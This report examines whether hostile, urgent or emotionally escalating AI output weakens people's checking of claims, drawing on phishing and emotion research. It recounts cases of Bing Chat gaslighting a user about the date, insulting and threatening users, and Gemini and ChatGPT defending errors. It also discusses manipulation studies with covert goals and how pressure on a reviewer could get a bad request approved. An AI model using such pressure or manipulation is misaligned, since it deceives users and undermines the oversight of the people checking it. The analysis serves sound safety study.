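# Hostile, urgent and emotionally escalating AI outputs and their effect on human scrutiny

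## The claim and its causal steps

Hostile output is text from an AI system that insults, accuses, threatens or blames the person it addresses. Hostility, urgency or rising emotion in a system's output may reduce scrutiny, which is the checking a person does before believing a claim or acting on a request. Users and developers rely on that checking to catch an AI system that is wrong or working against them. If they check less, they may believe a false claim or act on a harmful request, whether or not anyone intended that result.

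The best-known early case is Microsoft's Bing Chat, internally codenamed Sydney, which Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Microsoft (2023) later confirmed that it used GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. Within days, a user asked the chatbot where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced the exchange from Reddit in *Bing*. The chatbot replied that the film would not come out until December 2022. It gave the current date as 12 February 2023, but changed the year to 2022 when the user pointed out the contradiction, and invited the user to verify this on a device. When the user answered that a phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. A later message said "Please don't doubt me." Further replies called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" and ended with an ultimatum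 to apologise, stop arguing or start a new conversation "with a better attitude", along with a button for apologising.

Willison wondered whether the screenshots were a prank but concluded that they were probably genuine because they matched what other testers were seeing. Some of those testers received worse replies. The Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien, in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, described a conversation in which the chatbot denied its past errors, compared him to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. Microsoft, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, attributed such replies to sessions of 15 or more questions and to the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone. Session length cannot fully explain them, because O'Brien got defensive replies after only a handful of questions. Even so, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft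 curbed the emotional language mostly by shortening conversations. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #1*, gave the limits as five messages per chat and fifty per day.

Later systems have produced milder versions of the same quarrel. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025. By his own account, which appears in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model accused him of trickery and dismissed real articles as AI-generated fakes until he switched on its search tool. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) covered a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounted the letter e in a word and then defended the wrong count.

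The Reddit user and Karpathy both held firm, but each was arguing about the date, which anyone can look up, and neither had much to lose by continuing. It is less clear whether a person would hold firm if the claim were harder to check or if they needed something from the system.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and deception

Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, looked back on the episode as "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI". Whether "manipulative" is the right word depends on how it is defined. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper led by researchers at Google DeepMind, define persuasion as influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It includes both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons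 and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Deception is a type of manipulation that plants a false belief. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it works by force or by threats that leave the person no acceptable alternative.

The follow-up paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny, while manipulation can succeed even if it doesn't. On this account, a message that succeeds by discouraging scrutiny is manipulative even if every statement in it is true.

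Hostile output fits these categories awkwardly because it is so open. An influential philosophical account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defines manipulation as hidden influence, but people usually notice when they are called stubborn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging and guilt trips are just as visible, yet are commonly called manipulative. Some rival accounts define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, and others define it as trickery. The Bing quarrel had some of each. Telling the user that the phone was at fault is close to gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on someone else's. The ultimatum resembles emotional blackmail, in which the influencer threatens to withdraw or turn unpleasant.

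The border with coercion is also blurred. El-Sayed and colleagues list threats among the manipulative strategies open to a language model, but they also describe verbal coercion as the use of threatening tactics. It seems sensible to separate the two by the strength of the threat. A chatbot that threatens to end a conversation about cinema times leaves the user completely free. Bing Chat also told a student, Marvin von Hagen, that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. That threat would be more serious from a system able to carry it out.

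Process harm is also distinct from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's ability to reason and decide for themselves, and on the DeepMind account every act of manipulation causes it. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. Rational persuasion can also lead to outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone whom good arguments persuade to feed a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Process harm can also occur without outcome harm. If a chatbot bullies a user out of checking an answer that happens to be right, nothing bad follows, but the user has lost a check they would have needed had the answer been wrong.

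The distinction between process harm and outcome harm affects both law and measurement. Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as prohibiting manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which is a test of outcome. In their research, they measure a proxy for each kind of harm. Propensity, the proxy for process harm, is how often a model uses manipulative cues such as false urgency or appeals to fear. Efficacy, the proxy for outcome harm, is how much the model's output changes what people believe or do. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy in their experiments, so a count of hostile messages is not enough to estimate how many people gave way to them.

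### Inputs, origins and intent

Three features of AI output could plausibly affect scrutiny, and they do not always occur together. Provocation is output that arouses anger or indignation. An urgency cue is a statement that the person must act soon or lose something. Emotional escalation is a rise in emotional intensity over the turns of a conversation. The Bing quarrel combined provocation with escalation and contained almost no urgency. A courteous notice that a job will fail unless somebody approves it within ten minutes is urgent without being provocative. Escalation can also occur without hostility. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) reports that during a long conversation with the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose, Bing Chat declared its love for him and told him he did not really love his spouse. A finding about one of these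 features may not apply to the others.

Such output can also have different causes. It may be an accident, as in Microsoft's account of long sessions and mirrored tone. It may be a habit learned in training. El-Sayed and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model towards the answers human raters prefer, can teach it to project false confidence, and a model could learn a bullying manner the same way if that manner earned reward. Or it may be a deliberate tactic. In one condition of their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues instructed a model to use specific manipulative cues to pursue a covert goal. In another, they gave the model the covert goal and let it choose its method, but told it not to deceive. Pressure in the second condition is harder to classify because nobody asked for it, yet it serves a goal.

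Outsiders often cannot tell where a hostile output originated. Willison suspected that Microsoft had skipped the feedback training that OpenAI gave ChatGPT and had relied on written instructions, one of which asked for responses that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". His theory would attribute the hostility partly to the missing training and partly to the instruction to be entertaining, whereas Microsoft pointed to long sessions.

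An output's origin does not change its effect on scrutiny if the words, the reader's situation and the reader's beliefs about the source stay the same. A scolding that came from a statistical quirk then has the same effect as one that came from a plan. El-Sayed and colleagues accordingly define manipulation by whether an output is likely to convince someone by degrading their decision-making. Unlike Susser and colleagues, they do not require intention. The draft EU rules that they quote similarly covered techniques with either "the objective" or "the effect" of distorting behaviour. Some philosophers still require some state of mind. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent, in that they influence people without caring whether their method reveals any good reason to comply. Negligence comes closer to fitting a chatbot than malice does, though it is debatable whether a language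 model can be negligent.

O'Brien knew that the chatbot could not think or feel, but he told NPR that one could still "become deeply unsettled" by what it wrote. His account is a small piece of evidence that knowing there is no malice does not remove the emotional effect. It does not show that he checked anything less carefully, and he went on to report the chatbot's errors publicly.

Intent still matters in other ways. A system that used hostility as a tactic could direct it at the people and moments where it would be most effective, whereas accidental hostility occurs more or less at random. Intent also affects which remedy works. Shorter conversations may prevent accidental hostility that arises in long ones, but a system pursuing a goal may find another way to apply pressure.

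### The causal chain

The claim that hostility weakens scrutiny runs several steps together, and a short formula helps to keep them apart:

S = e(1 − cd)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Bing quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| S | The chance that a bad claim or request succeeds | The user would have accepted that it was 2022 |
| e | The chance that the person stays engaged and would comply if nothing seemed wrong | The ultimatum invited the user to leave |
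| c | The chance that the person checks | "Please don't doubt me" discouraged checking |
| d | The chance that a check finds the fault and the person acts on it | The replies blamed the phone and asked for an apology |

The formula comes from counting the ways a bad claim can get past someone who is engaged and willing. Here c is the chance that such a person checks the claim, and d is the chance that a check, once made, stops it. Either the person does not check, with probability 1 − c, or the person checks and the check fails, with probability c(1 − d). These add up to 1 − cd. Multiplying by e accounts for people who walk away or would have refused anyway.

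The symbol d covers both finding the fault and pursuing it, and hostile output could interfere with either. A person may miss the fault because the system has cast doubt on the device used to check, as Bing's replies did with the phone. Or the person may find the fault but drop the matter to avoid more insults. The Bing quarrel shows why c and d need separate symbols. The chatbot told the user to check the date on a device, which if anything raised c, and then disputed the result. A study that recorded only whether people looked something up would miss that kind of influence.

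Skipping a check makes little difference to S if checks seldom find the fault (small d). It makes the most difference when a check would almost certainly have found the fault, as a glance at a calendar would.

The claim under examination is that hostility, urgency or escalation lowers c, d or both. But hostility may also lower e, because people close the window on a machine that insults them. If e′, c′ and d′ are the values under hostility, a bad claim does better only when e′(1 − c′d′) is greater than e(1 − cd), so the claim must gain more from weaker checking than it loses from people leaving. Threat modellers can put assumed numbers into the inequality, but the formula is only an aid to thought. It treats checking as a single event, although people in a long conversation may check several times. The quantities also depend on one another, since the suspicion that makes someone check also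 makes them readier to leave.

The direction is easier to predict for flattery. El-Sayed and colleagues review evidence that politeness and praise make people view a system more favourably and trust it more, where trust means a willingness to depend on another party despite the possibility of bad consequences. A person who trusts a flattering assistant is more likely to keep using it and less likely to check its output. In the formula, e goes up and c goes down, and both changes raise S. The worry about sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, therefore doesn't depend on one effect outweighing the other.

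Hostility also makes people wary. According to the same review, anger sometimes increases counter-argument, while guilt makes agreement easier. An insult may cause reactance, the urge to resist that people feel when their freedom to choose seems threatened. Something like this seems to have happened with Bing. The user argued with the chatbot for many turns and then posted the whole exchange. Many strangers then checked the chatbot's work, so on that evidence c rose.

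But the public record is a poor guide to how often this happens. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad conversations were "a handful" among about a million tester previews, but Microsoft could only have heard about the ones somebody noticed. People post arguments with a chatbot when they know they are right, so someone who gave in and kept believing the phone was wrong would have had no reason to share the conversation.

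Fraudsters hurry and frighten their targets, which suggests that pressure can work in some settings even though it puts other people on guard. The formula gives some idea of which settings those might be. A person who only wants to know when a film is showing can leave at the first insult, so e drops and the hostility fails. A reviewer, whose approval an AI system needs for its work or request, usually cannot leave. In that case e may hardly fall, and the result depends on how the pressure affects c and d.

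## How urgency reduces checking

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as a bank, an employer or another trusted party to obtain a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. Many phishing messages contain an urgency cue, and psychologists and security researchers have run many experiments on whether such cues work. These experiments are the best place to start in asking whether haste makes people check less.

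### An urgent message, step by step

A phishing email might appear to come from an employer's IT department and warn that the recipient's files will disappear in 24 hours unless they follow a link and confirm their account. *Phishing Codebook* (2024), a guide for classifying phishing emails, gives "files will be lost in 24hrs" as a sample urgency cue and explains that senders use such wording to fluster the receiver. Text messages often allow even less time. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on phishing by text, quotes "within 4 hours". A deadline only matters if missing it has consequences, so the sender threatens a loss, in this case of the files.

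If the warning frightens the recipient, they focus mostly on the files and the deadline, and less on the sender's address, which may end in an odd domain name. They could hover over the link to see where it leads, or ring the IT department, but either check takes time that seems to be running out. They skip both, click the link and type in the password.

*Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), an eye-tracking experiment, provides some direct evidence that people skip checking an email's sender. Participants who looked at the sender were less likely to fall for phishing. In 94 cases, people fell for an email because they trusted its sender, but they had spent more than two seconds reading the sender's details in only 10 of those cases. Some participants named time pressure as a reason for their mistakes. The short glances could also have been habit, so the study is stronger evidence that people skip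 the check than of why they do.

Each step can fail. The recipient may keep no files at work, or may know that the IT department never writes like this. The steps also affect different parts of the formula S = e(1 − cd). A deadline may lower c, the chance that the recipient checks, and may also raise e, the chance that they engage with the message, because an urgent request seems more important. Both changes produce more clicks, so researchers cannot distinguish them by counting clicks.

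### Why a deadline might work

The simplest explanation is that hurried people reason less. Stajano and Wilson's typology of scams includes a "time principle", which *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) summarises as putting people under time pressure so that they decide irrationally. The paper applied the typology to scam texts that British phone users had reported to 7726, the number for suspicious messages, and found the time principle in every type of scam it classified this way. Psychologists often explain the effect with dual-process theory, in which hurried people have time only for fast, intuitive judgement and not for slow, effortful reasoning. *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, by Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, adds that readers normally concentrate on an email's content and question whether it is genuine only if something looks wrong. On this view, a hurried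 reader may never consider whether to check.

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, gives a different reason. Strong visceral factors, which include hunger, pain, craving and emotions such as fear and anger, crowd out nearly every goal except relieving the feeling. They narrow people's attention to whatever would bring relief, to the present over the future, and to themselves over others. Loewenstein observes that con men and high-pressure salespeople insist on immediate action, "presumably" because they know that such feelings fade. On this account, a deadline works more by getting people to act while the feeling lasts than by limiting their time to think.

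The two explanations differ on who is at risk. Someone who is calm but short of time is at risk according to the time principle, but much less so according to Loewenstein. Someone who is frightened but has plenty of time is at risk according to Loewenstein, and would benefit from a pause even without learning anything new, which is part of the case for enforced pauses. Loewenstein offers the remark about con men as an illustration and does not test it on fraud victims. The theory also implies that stronger pressure isn't always more effective, because people handle mild feelings fairly sensibly, whereas extreme fear can make them panic or freeze, and freezing keeps them from clicking.

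A third explanation is that urgency makes people pay more attention to a message, but to the wrong parts of it. Vishwanath and colleagues built a model of phishing from a group whom real fraudsters had targeted. They found that urgency cues prompt more processing and may distract from the signs of fraud, according to *Testing individual differences in phishing vulnerability within an integrated, information processing model*, a summary by the security company CybSafe. If so, the victim may read the email closely and still miss those signs, which would lower d, the chance that a check succeeds, without changing c.

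Narrowed attention does not always help the scammer. *Attention, Self-Control, and Health Behaviors* describes "attentional myopia", in which people with little attention to spare respond only to the most noticeable cue. They have less self-control when that cue tempts them and more when it suggests restraint. The model comes from work on health, but it extends naturally to phishing. One recipient of the IT email might mainly notice the threat to the files, while another who has had security training might mainly notice the pressure and slow down.

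### Deadlines, time limits and workload

Researchers use "time pressure" for at least three situations. The first is a stated deadline, which is only a claim in a message, and the recipient may have hours to spare. The second is a real time limit, which leaves the recipient a few minutes regardless of any stated deadline. The third is a heavy workload, in which the recipient has many tasks to do in the same period and gives each less attention. A scammer can write a deadline into any message, but real time limits and heavy workloads usually come from the victim's own circumstances, which the scammer can exploit only by choosing a busy moment.

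The literature often conflates these three situations. For example, Rajagulasingam and Taylor (2021), in *The roles of self-control, need for cognition, impulsivity and viewing time*, discuss time pressure as a persuasion technique in phishing emails, then impose it on their participants as a viewing limit. Auton and Sturman (2025), in *Persuasion under pressure*, treat persuasion principles and time constraints as separate influences on phishing susceptibility. The distinction matters because experiments on the three situations have given rather different results.

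#### Stated deadlines

In *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, Raywood-Burke, Jones and Morgan (2023) isolated the effect of a stated deadline. They asked 271 people in the UK to imagine working for a technology supplier and to say whether they would respond to each of 30 emails. The emails covered five subjects, each in six versions: urgency, authority, scarcity, urgency with authority, urgency with scarcity, and no persuasion technique. Participants had no time limit, so the only time pressure came from the wording. The table gives the share who said they would respond to each of four versions.

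| Subject of the email | No technique | Urgency | Authority | Urgency and authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference invitation | 24.4% | 38.0% | 69.7% | 46.1% |
| Invoice to confirm | 83.0% | 87.5% | 84.9% | 85.6% |
| Risk of losing access to a work account or folders | 36.9% | 41.0% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| Risk of losing pay or leave | 51.3% | 77.5% | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Survey request | 46.9% | 25.1% | 69.0% | 40.5% |

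Urgency raised responses sharply when pay or leave was at stake and cut them by almost half for the survey. The increase for the conference narrowly missed the threshold, which the researchers had made strict because they ran 146 tests. The other two increases were small enough to be due to chance. The deadline made almost no difference to messages about lost account access, a classic phishing story. The effects of different techniques also did not simply add together. Adding urgency to an authoritative survey request reduced responses from 69% to 40.5%.

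Raywood-Burke and colleagues suggest that people weigh what they stand to gain or lose by replying. That fits the results for pay, since an employee has good reason to correct a payroll error quickly, while an urgent survey may seem strange. However, each percentage comes from a single email, so an odd phrase in one of them could account for part of a difference. The emails also showed no sender's address or working link, so participants had nothing to check. With cd close to zero, S is roughly equal to e, so the experiment mostly shows when urgency makes people willing to respond and cannot show that urgency stopped them from checking.

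Evidence from workplaces also suggests that urgency helps scammers. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which tabulates field studies of phishing, includes a study by Williams, Hinds and Joinson of nine simulated phishing emails that a large British public organisation sent to about 62,000 employees. Both urgency and authority increased clicks, and authority had the larger effect. However, the study covered only nine emails, and the urgent ones may have shared other features that affected clicks.

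*Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) found that average susceptibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.695 for emails with urgency cues and 0.529 for those without, the largest gap for any feature tested. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) looked at payments instead of clicks and found them heavily concentrated in encounters where the scammer had hurried the target. The association is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005), but the sample was very small, and the causation could run the other way, because scammers have most reason to press targets who already seem close to paying.

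#### Real time limits

In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) showed 224 students and staff 36 emails, half of them phishing, and asked how likely each was to be genuine. One group had a real time limit of five minutes for the whole set, or about eight seconds per email. The other worked at its own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes, or 17 to 25 seconds per email.

The researchers measured accuracy with a discrimination score from signal detection theory, which separates skill from a tendency to call everything suspicious. The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of phishing emails a person catches, F is the share of genuine emails they wrongly flag, and z converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve. A score of zero means guessing. People with the limit averaged 1.00 and people without it averaged 1.19. For someone who favours neither answer, those scores correspond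 to judging about 69% and 72% of emails correctly.

Cutting the time by half or more made people slightly worse at judging emails. The effect was statistically significant, but Jones and colleagues call it relatively small and note that a stricter limit might have a larger effect. Nobody in either group got all 36 emails right, which suggests that these judgements are hard even without time pressure. In a doctoral thesis, Jones (2016) reports that time pressure and a distracting verbal task can each reduce accuracy, so time pressure is not the only thing that uses up attention.

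Rajagulasingam and Taylor gave 122 psychology students up to 14 seconds to view each of 32 emails and recorded how long they looked. Students who looked for longer were more accurate, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.29 on the four measures of accuracy. Viewing time therefore accounted for about 6% to 8% of the variation in accuracy between students. Part of that may reflect motivation, since students who took the task seriously would probably both look for longer and think harder.

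#### Workload

An experiment on workload by Zhuo and colleagues, presented at a 2024 workshop of the NDSS security symposium, produced the least expected results. The 26 participants, who were students and staff, stood in for a sick colleague who was organising an event, and filled in planning tables using the emails in the colleague's inbox. They received 15 emails in a quiet 15-minute session and 30 in a busy session of the same length. Each session included two phishing emails. The researchers told participants to report anything suspicious, but not that the study was about phishing.

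The busy session put people under strain. Wrist sensors picked up more peaks in the skin's electrical activity, a sign of arousal, and average reading time fell from 21.3 seconds per email to 11.4. Participants hovered over links in 14% of emails in the busy session and 9% in the quiet one. Eight people clicked on at least one phishing link or attachment in the busy session, compared with twelve in the quiet one. The researchers had expected busy participants to hover over fewer links and click on more phishing. The difference in clicking could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that busy people click more.

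Each session included two phishing emails, one that looked relevant to the event and one that did not. In the busy session, eight people fell for the relevant email and nobody fell for the other. In the quiet session, eleven fell for the relevant email and five for the other. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that relevance matters more under load, but warn that they ran this analysis after seeing the main result. Busy people fell for the relevant email no more often than unhurried people did, and they stopped falling for the irrelevant one. In the formula, workload lowered e for messages that looked like a distraction.

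Earlier research on workload is also divided, and the source of the load seems to matter as much as the amount. Zhuo and colleagues cite a simulated campaign in hospitals in which workload was related to clicking. They also cite a study in which people under high mental load were less susceptible, because the load came from judging whether messages were legitimate.

### When urgency gives the scam away

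Some people have learned from repeated warnings to treat urgency in a message as a sign of fraud. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had the language model GPT-4o write phishing emails tailored to 180 American workers, who rated how convincing each one was and explained why. They mentioned urgency 82 times, 43 times as making an email more convincing and 39 times as making it more suspicious. One worker said that a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking". Another became more alert on noticing pressure and asked, "Why must this be urgent?" By comparison, gifts, favours and other benefits drew 72 favourable mentions and 23 unfavourable ones.

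In interviews about phishing texts, urgency more often raised suspicion. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), eight of 25 participants mentioned urgent wording, and six of the eight said it would make them less likely to click. The other two would have clicked to fix the problem as soon as possible. One of them had seen a warning about suspicious activity on a university account and wanted to sort it out "right away".

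These reports probably overstate people's resistance. The workers in the study by Francia and colleagues knew that every email was simulated phishing, and it is easier to be wary of pressure when asked for an opinion on it. In the British workplace study, employees said they relied on cues such as whether the sender was authentic, but their clicks were associated with urgency and authority cues. The Cardiff participants, however, had not been told that the emails were suspect, and urgency still halved their interest in the survey. A deadline seems to need a believable reason, and without one it can raise c by prompting a check that the recipient would not otherwise have made.

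### The long confidence trick

Some of the most common scams begin without any urgency. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* found that people most often reported "wrong number" scam texts, friendly messages that seem to have reached the wrong person. These made up 34,949 of roughly 214,000 distinct scam texts, well ahead of fake bank messages. In one sample of a conversational scam, the sender sends love to a "mate" and apologises for having been out of touch. The sender wants a reply, which can lead to "pig butchering", in which the fraudster builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months before steering the target towards a fake investment.

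The researchers assign the time lure to wrong-number scams as well, but a cheerful greeting with no deadline fits that label poorly. Their figures count texts that people found suspicious enough to report, so they are weak evidence of how often each method succeeds or how much money it brings in. The figures do show that many fraudsters think a slow start is worth the effort.

Patience reduces checking in a different way, by building trust. A stranger who demands money on the first day invites suspicion, whereas a friend of two months may not. As trust grows, e rises and c falls, much as they do with flattery. But the target also has weeks to look things up or talk to a relative, so the fraudster has to get past those checks or make them seem unnecessary. A long con can also end with urgency, such as a sudden emergency or an investment that closes tonight, and by then the deadline comes from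 someone the target trusts.

Urgency is one of many techniques that scammers use. *PreScam* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how scams unfold, sorts these techniques into nine groups, including urgency, authority, liking, invented stories that build trust, and appeals to kindness. Rajagulasingam and Taylor cite an analysis of real phishing emails in which 57% contained a time restriction, fewer than used authority or an emotional appeal. An AI system could also weaken scrutiny without hurrying anyone, and an assistant that someone consults every day has plenty of time to earn their trust.

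### Fewer checks or worse ones

Most of this research counts clicks, replies or payments, which combine e, c and d in one number. The clearest evidence on d comes from Jones and colleagues, who told everyone to judge every email. This kept c close to 1 in both groups, so the time limit could only affect d, how well people judged. The correlation between viewing time and accuracy is also relevant to d, and so is the idea that urgency draws attention away from signs of fraud.

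Evidence on c is thinner. Hovering over links measures c directly, and it did not decline under a heavy workload, although workload differs from a stated deadline. Role-playing experiments offer some support for a fall in c, since urgency can make people less inclined to look for more information before they reply. The people who told interviewers that pressure puts them on guard were describing a rise in c.

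The size of the effect depends heavily on whether urgency lowers c or d. Suppose that someone is willing to comply and checks every message, so that e and c are both 1. If a time limit cuts d from 0.72 to 0.69, as the scores in the experiment by Jones and colleagues would imply, the scam's chance of success rises from 28% to 31%. Now suppose that d stays at 0.7 and urgency halves c from 0.8 to 0.4. The chance of success rises from 44% to 72%. These two values of c are invented, but the comparison suggests that any large effect of urgency on scrutiny probably comes from people not checking at all.

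Checking more often doesn't help if the method of checking is unreliable. None of the participants Zhuo and colleagues interviewed mentioned looking at the actual web address behind a link. Four said they would open links or attachments without much thought and use what they found there to decide whether the email was genuine, but opening them is what the sender of a fraudulent email wants. A user who asks a chatbot to confirm its own urgent warning is relying on a similarly unreliable check.

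## What anger and fear do to judgement

Loewenstein's theory, which attributes the force of a deadline to the feelings it arouses, treats anger and fear much alike. Later experiments suggest that they affect judgement differently, and that anger's effect depends partly on its target. A chatbot that insults a user will probably make the user angry at the chatbot. If it says a bank has cheated the user, the user gets angry at the bank and sees the chatbot as an ally.

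### An experiment with misleading advertisements

Researchers at Stanford University ran the experiment that comes closest to combining anger with fraud (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017, *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*). They put 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 people aged 30 to 40 into an excited, angry or neutral state, then showed them advertisements that the US Federal Trade Commission had designated as misleading.

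A rigged computer game was used to induce the emotions. In each round, players had to press a key while a star was on the screen, with money at stake. In the anger version, players won a fairly large sum, such as $5, early in each block of 18 rounds, then lost about 50 cents at a time while hearing booing or a buzzer. The excitement version began with a loss and continued with small wins and applause. In the neutral version, players won or lost little money and heard no sounds. After each of the eight blocks, players looked at one advertisement for 30 seconds. They then rated how much they believed a specific claim in it and how likely they would be to buy the product if it were available locally and cost did not matter.

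The game did not affect everyone as intended, so the main analysis covers only the 139 people (71 older and 68 younger) whose reported feelings matched their group. Angry participants (p = 0.019) and excited participants (p = 0.021) both expressed a stronger intention to buy than the neutral group, but neither group believed the advertisements measurably more.

In the journal article on this experiment, the researchers compared the age groups directly and found no significant difference in the effect of anger (p = 0.50) or excitement (p = 0.77). A later review, *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud*, accordingly cites the experiment as evidence about both young and old. Many other accounts say that arousal affected only the older participants. That claim comes from an earlier brief by Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, *Heightened Emotional States Increase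 Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults*, and Stanford News repeated it in *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions*. The brief used only the first half of the game and analysed each age group separately. An effect can reach statistical significance in one small group and miss it in another even if the groups don't really differ.

Older participants were more willing to buy in every condition, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for intelligence scores or reaction times. Research on age and fraud is also mixed, according to *Spot the Scam* (2026), and older people may just be more likely to report their losses. So there is little reason to treat the effect of arousal as a problem specific to old age.

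The gap between participants' intention to buy and their belief in the claims may matter more than their age. The aroused participants seem to have doubted the claims about as much as everyone else but wanted the products more, which suggests that arousal did not make them more gullible. People in that state may act against a doubt they still hold. In the formula S = e(1 − cd), arousal may lower d by making people less likely to act on a fault they have found, or it may just raise e. Either way, a pause would probably help an agitated user more than extra facts, as Loewenstein's theory also implies. Kircanski and colleagues recommend that people facing a high-pressure sale commit beforehand to deciding the next day.

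That interpretation goes somewhat beyond the data. Nobody spent any money, and the researchers told participants to ignore the price when answering the question about buying. Someone might also want a suitcase or a doll even if one claim about it is false. The researchers had no honest advertisements for comparison, so they could not rule out that arousal made products in general more attractive. They asked participants how pleasant and how aroused they felt, but not whether they felt angry, so some of the "angry" group may have been anxious or merely frustrated. They also left out 92 people who did not react as intended, which is a weakness because people who react strongly to a game may also react strongly to advertisements. The effect was weaker when those 92 people were included.

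### Whether angry people think less carefully

Psychologists have argued since the 1990s about whether anger makes people rely on heuristics, which are mental shortcuts such as trusting an expert without following the argument. *Negative affect and social perception* (Bodenhausen, 1994) reported three experiments in which anger had this effect. In the first, angry participants made more stereotyped judgements about other people than sad participants, who did not differ from those in a neutral mood. In the other two, participants read arguments for unpopular positions, and the angry ones relied more on the arguer's credibility.

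Tiedens and Linton (2001) explained such results by how certain people feel. Angry people tend to feel sure of what happened and who is to blame, while frightened people feel unsure. In their experiments, people feeling emotions associated with uncertainty, such as fear, processed persuasive messages more carefully than people feeling emotions associated with certainty, such as anger. On this account, angry people are able to check a claim but don't see the need because they already feel sure.

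Moons and Mackie's *Thinking Straight While Seeing Red* (2007) reports three studies in which induced anger promoted analytic thinking. Researchers usually test for this by giving some people strong arguments and others weak ones. If the strong arguments persuade more, people must have been paying attention to the content. Angry participants, including those who don't usually enjoy thinking hard, told strong arguments from weak ones better than participants in a neutral mood.

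Several other experiments have found advantages to anger. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described a study in which Maia Young and colleagues had 97 undergraduates write about something that had made them very angry, something sad or something mundane. The students then read about a debate on which they already had an opinion, the use of hands-free phones in cars. The angry students were less prone to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking out information that supports an existing view. In *The Unique Role of Anger among Negative Emotions in Goal-Directed Decision Making*, Khan, DePaoli and Maimaran reported six studies in which angry people made choices that fitted their goals better than sad or frightened people did, and were less biased by how the options were presented.

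Some of the disagreement may come from confusing ability with willingness. Shields, Moons and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Negative Affect on Cognition*, induced anxiety or anger and then measured executive function, the abilities people use to control and focus their thoughts. Anxiety impaired executive function, but anger did not. Angry people can therefore probably think hard when they have a reason to, but may not bother when they feel certain. Moons also worked on *Thinking Straight While Seeing Red*, so the two studies are not fully independent support for the same side.

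The strength of the anger may also matter. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) combined 55 studies with 6,805 participants. Eleven of those studies compared strong arguments with weak ones. In the six where participants were only mildly or moderately angry, anger slightly increased agreement with strong arguments (r = 0.10) but not with weak ones (r = −0.04). In the five where they were angrier, argument quality made no detectable difference. That would fit the theory that intense anger overwhelms careful thought, but eleven studies are too few to settle it. Anger in laboratory studies is also mild, because ethics committees do not let researchers make participants extremely angry.

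These experiments give no good reason to expect anger alone to make people check less. They do suggest that an angry person who takes a mental shortcut will use whichever one comes to mind most easily. When angry, a user who thinks computers are reliable might accept a chatbot's claim more readily, while a user who thinks chatbots make things up might dismiss it.

### Fear and a way out

Anger and fear have opposite effects on how people perceive risk. Kircanski and colleagues cite work by Lerner and colleagues in which anger made people more optimistic about risks and readier to take them, while fear made them more pessimistic and more cautious. This caution does not necessarily protect frightened people from fraud, because they direct it at the danger the message describes, which may not be the real one. For example, someone who receives a fake warning about a hacked bank account may feel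 they are being careful as they type their password into a fraudulent page.

Most of the evidence on frightening messages comes from public health. A fear appeal describes a danger, such as lung cancer, and recommends an action that would avert it. Its success depends heavily on perceived efficacy, the belief that the action would work and that one could carry it out. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when the message also conveyed high efficacy. Strong fear with low efficacy led to the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject, in which people try to get rid of the fear rather than the danger.

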